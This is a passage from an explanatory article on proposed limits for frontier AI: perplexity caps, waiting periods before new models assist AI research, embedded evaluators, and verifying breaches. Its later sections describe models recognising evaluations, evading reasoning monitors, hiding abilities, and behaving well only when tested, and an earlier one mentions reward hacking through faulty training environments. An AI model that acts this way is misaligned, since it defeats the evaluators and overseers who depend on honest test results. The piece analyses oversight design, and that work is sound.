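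Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the score. They normally want to look strong, but a cap would give them a reason to make their models look weak. For example, the owner of a model with a true loss of 0.69 could submit a version whose predictions are 90 percent the model's own and 10 percent random guessing. Each correct token would then get about nine tenths of its former probability, which would raise the loss by about 0.11, to 0.80, while the original model remained as capable as before. Inspectors who read the code would catch this, but Kaplan points out that changes to the training recipe or the test format can also worsen the score without weakening the model. These changes are harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering.

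He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get rewards in ways its developers never intended. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also spend the time under a cap finding better ways to pretrain, then improve rapidly once they were allowed past the limit.

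Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures. He also wants companies to track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His response addresses only part of Pachocki's proposal, which had already asked for limits that use "perplexity and other measurements". They still have to agree on which measurements should be used to stop a company, and at what values.

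### What a shared test would need

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own private code, so their scores are not comparable. Kaplan says that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) points out that using the same code would not be enough to make the scores comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, and a model that predicts smaller pieces tends to have a lower loss on each.

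Suppose two companies' models predict a page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 90. The first company's model divides the page into 100 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.90, close to GPT-4's. The second's divides it into 130, so its loss per token is 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's window. A limit on loss per token would stop the second company but leave the first room for years of progress, even though their models are equally good.

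Dividing the total by the number of characters removes the difference. If the page has 400 characters, both models score 0.225. OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that such a correction was easy and that Pachocki had not made a detailed proposal. Manheim objects that other companies should not have to explain why a rule needs correcting before it is fair. The same difficulty may affect OpenAI's own curve, because GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4.

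A shared test would also need text that no developer had trained on, which rules out most of the public internet. Companies are unlikely to give their private code to rivals, so a neutral body might have to commission new material, keep it secret and replace it regularly. The test would need a lot of this material. OpenAI acknowledges that its own test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve partly reflects how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

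The testers would also need the raw pretrained model, which leading companies seldom release, and proof that it was the one the company used. The confidential computing described earlier might make such access acceptable. Deliberate underperformance would still be a problem. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that sabotaging it on a known set of text would be trivial. Keeping the text secret therefore matters as much as choosing the right unit.

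A limit on loss partly avoids the problem that capability tests come too late. Developers track the loss throughout pretraining, so a company that wants to comply can stop a run as the loss approaches the limit.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay. *Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

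Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Each generation of models helps build the next, and a delay in every cycle keeps the process from accelerating out of control. Unlike a cap, the speed limit does not require anyone to specify how capable a model may safely become.

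Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

The effect may be small, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI development might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, even one extra year would require companies to leave each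 new model unused for almost six months.

Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He pictures a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe course is to stop. The comparison is fair if the edge could be anywhere. Slowing down helps only if the driver can use the extra time to locate the edge, which is what Amodei expects safety researchers to do. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a "first small step".

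### What an outsider could see of a breach

Satellite images and power readings can show that a data centre exists and perhaps that it is training a model, but not the model's loss or what its owner is using it for. The next table lists what a breach of each rule would involve and what evidence it would leave.

| Rule | A breach | What an outsider could see | Evidence inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
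| Limit on loss | Pretraining a model past the agreed score | A large training run, at most | The raw model and the record of its training |
| Waiting period | Using a new model for capability research too soon | Nothing distinctive | Logs of who used the model and for what |
| Announced pause in training | Continuing the run | Power use, if the site was doing little else | Records of the jobs the chips ran |

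Compliance with the waiting period is hard to check, even with the logs. Anthropic's trial forbids only research that aims to improve capability, so its staff may still use the model for safety research during the 14 days. A request to make a training program run faster could serve either kind of research, so an inspector might have to ask what the engineer meant to do with the result. The inspector and the company could also disagree about when a model counts as trained and which models advance the frontier.

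Because logs last, an inspector who arrives in the third month can still find a breach from the first week, as long as nobody has altered the records. As with other random checks, the inspector would have to sample enough entries and recognise forbidden research among them.

A company's released products are a poor guide to what it has built. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A rival that judged Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden lead weakens an agreement to pace. Kaplan shortened the lag before rivals could learn of the lead by publishing the charts, but a company that meant to breach a limit would not publish its score.

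### Evaluators inside the companies

Both proposed limits therefore depend on someone having access to a company's internal records. Under Amodei's plan, this would be embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but have much the same access as employees. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. As a precedent, he cites the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

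In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

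The right to publish matters because a rival can respond only to a breach it hears about, but the power to redact could cancel much of that benefit. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its perplexity scores because they show competitors where it stands, so a company could plausibly treat the score as confidential. Before Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic already contained such scores, though he had no inside information. An agreement could avoid this problem by letting evaluators always publish whether a company was within the limit, even if the exact score stayed secret. The sensor used under the 1987 missile treaty worked on the same principle.

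Reporting delays matter more for the waiting period. If evaluators found a breach in the second week and the company held up their report for two months, a 60-day wait would end before anyone outside could react.

METR is well placed to run a shared test because it has people inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and could in principle give both companies' models the same text. But it works there only with the companies' permission. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. Without it, a company under competitive pressure could narrow the evaluators' access. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House accord will have a related problem, since each will depend on the company it inspects for its fee. A company that rejected both METR's evaluators and the accord's auditors would have no embedded evaluators.

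### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators with complete access would still have trouble interpreting some tests, because models increasingly notice when somebody is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra records more signs of such awareness than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki expects awareness of both evaluation and training to increase further.

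A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. But suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in a tenth of the situations it believes are real. If it suspects 96 of 100 tests, only the other four can reveal the misbehaviour, and there is a 66 percent chance that all four come out clean. If the same model suspected none of the tests, 100 clean results would be almost impossible.

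This affects some of the proposed measures more than others. Perplexity is measured from a raw model's predictions, before reinforcement learning has taught it to pursue tasks, so the model is less likely to underperform on purpose, and its owner is still the most likely to cheat. Deliberate underperformance is a greater risk in tests of a finished model's capability or its ability to evade monitoring. A model good enough at evading monitoring might hide that ability when tested for it. The additions Kaplan wants would fill the largest gap in a perplexity limit, but they depend on evidence that is becoming harder to trust.

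The same weakness affects the condition for going beyond a limit. Companies would have to show that they could understand and monitor their models, and good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of this. They might need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as measurements of its internal workings. Stein-Perlman doubts that anybody will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If that is right, companies would have to either stop indefinitely or weaken the condition.

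### Who would gain from a limit

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. The suspicion is natural when market leaders propose the limits, choose the measure and score themselves. Auditors and evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one. A pause can also keep rivals from overtaking a leader, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day he announced the 14-day wait. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the wait to cost the company much.

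Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. A cap on capability would protect incumbents less than a costly licence to enter the market, because it would stop the most advanced companies first and let their rivals catch up. The waiting period applies only to new frontier models, so a start-up that builds weaker ones would not have to wait. The strongest companies would benefit most from a loose cap that let them keep advancing through reinforcement learning, with which they already have the most experience.

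Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Manheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, or a delay before companies deploy new models, because a limit on finished models lets better training methods accumulate. He argues that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole those methods.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, objects that Amodei relies too heavily on a slowdown inside the United States. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would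 resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Amodei would also seek China's cooperation, but he would not pause research and would keep the export controls on chips.
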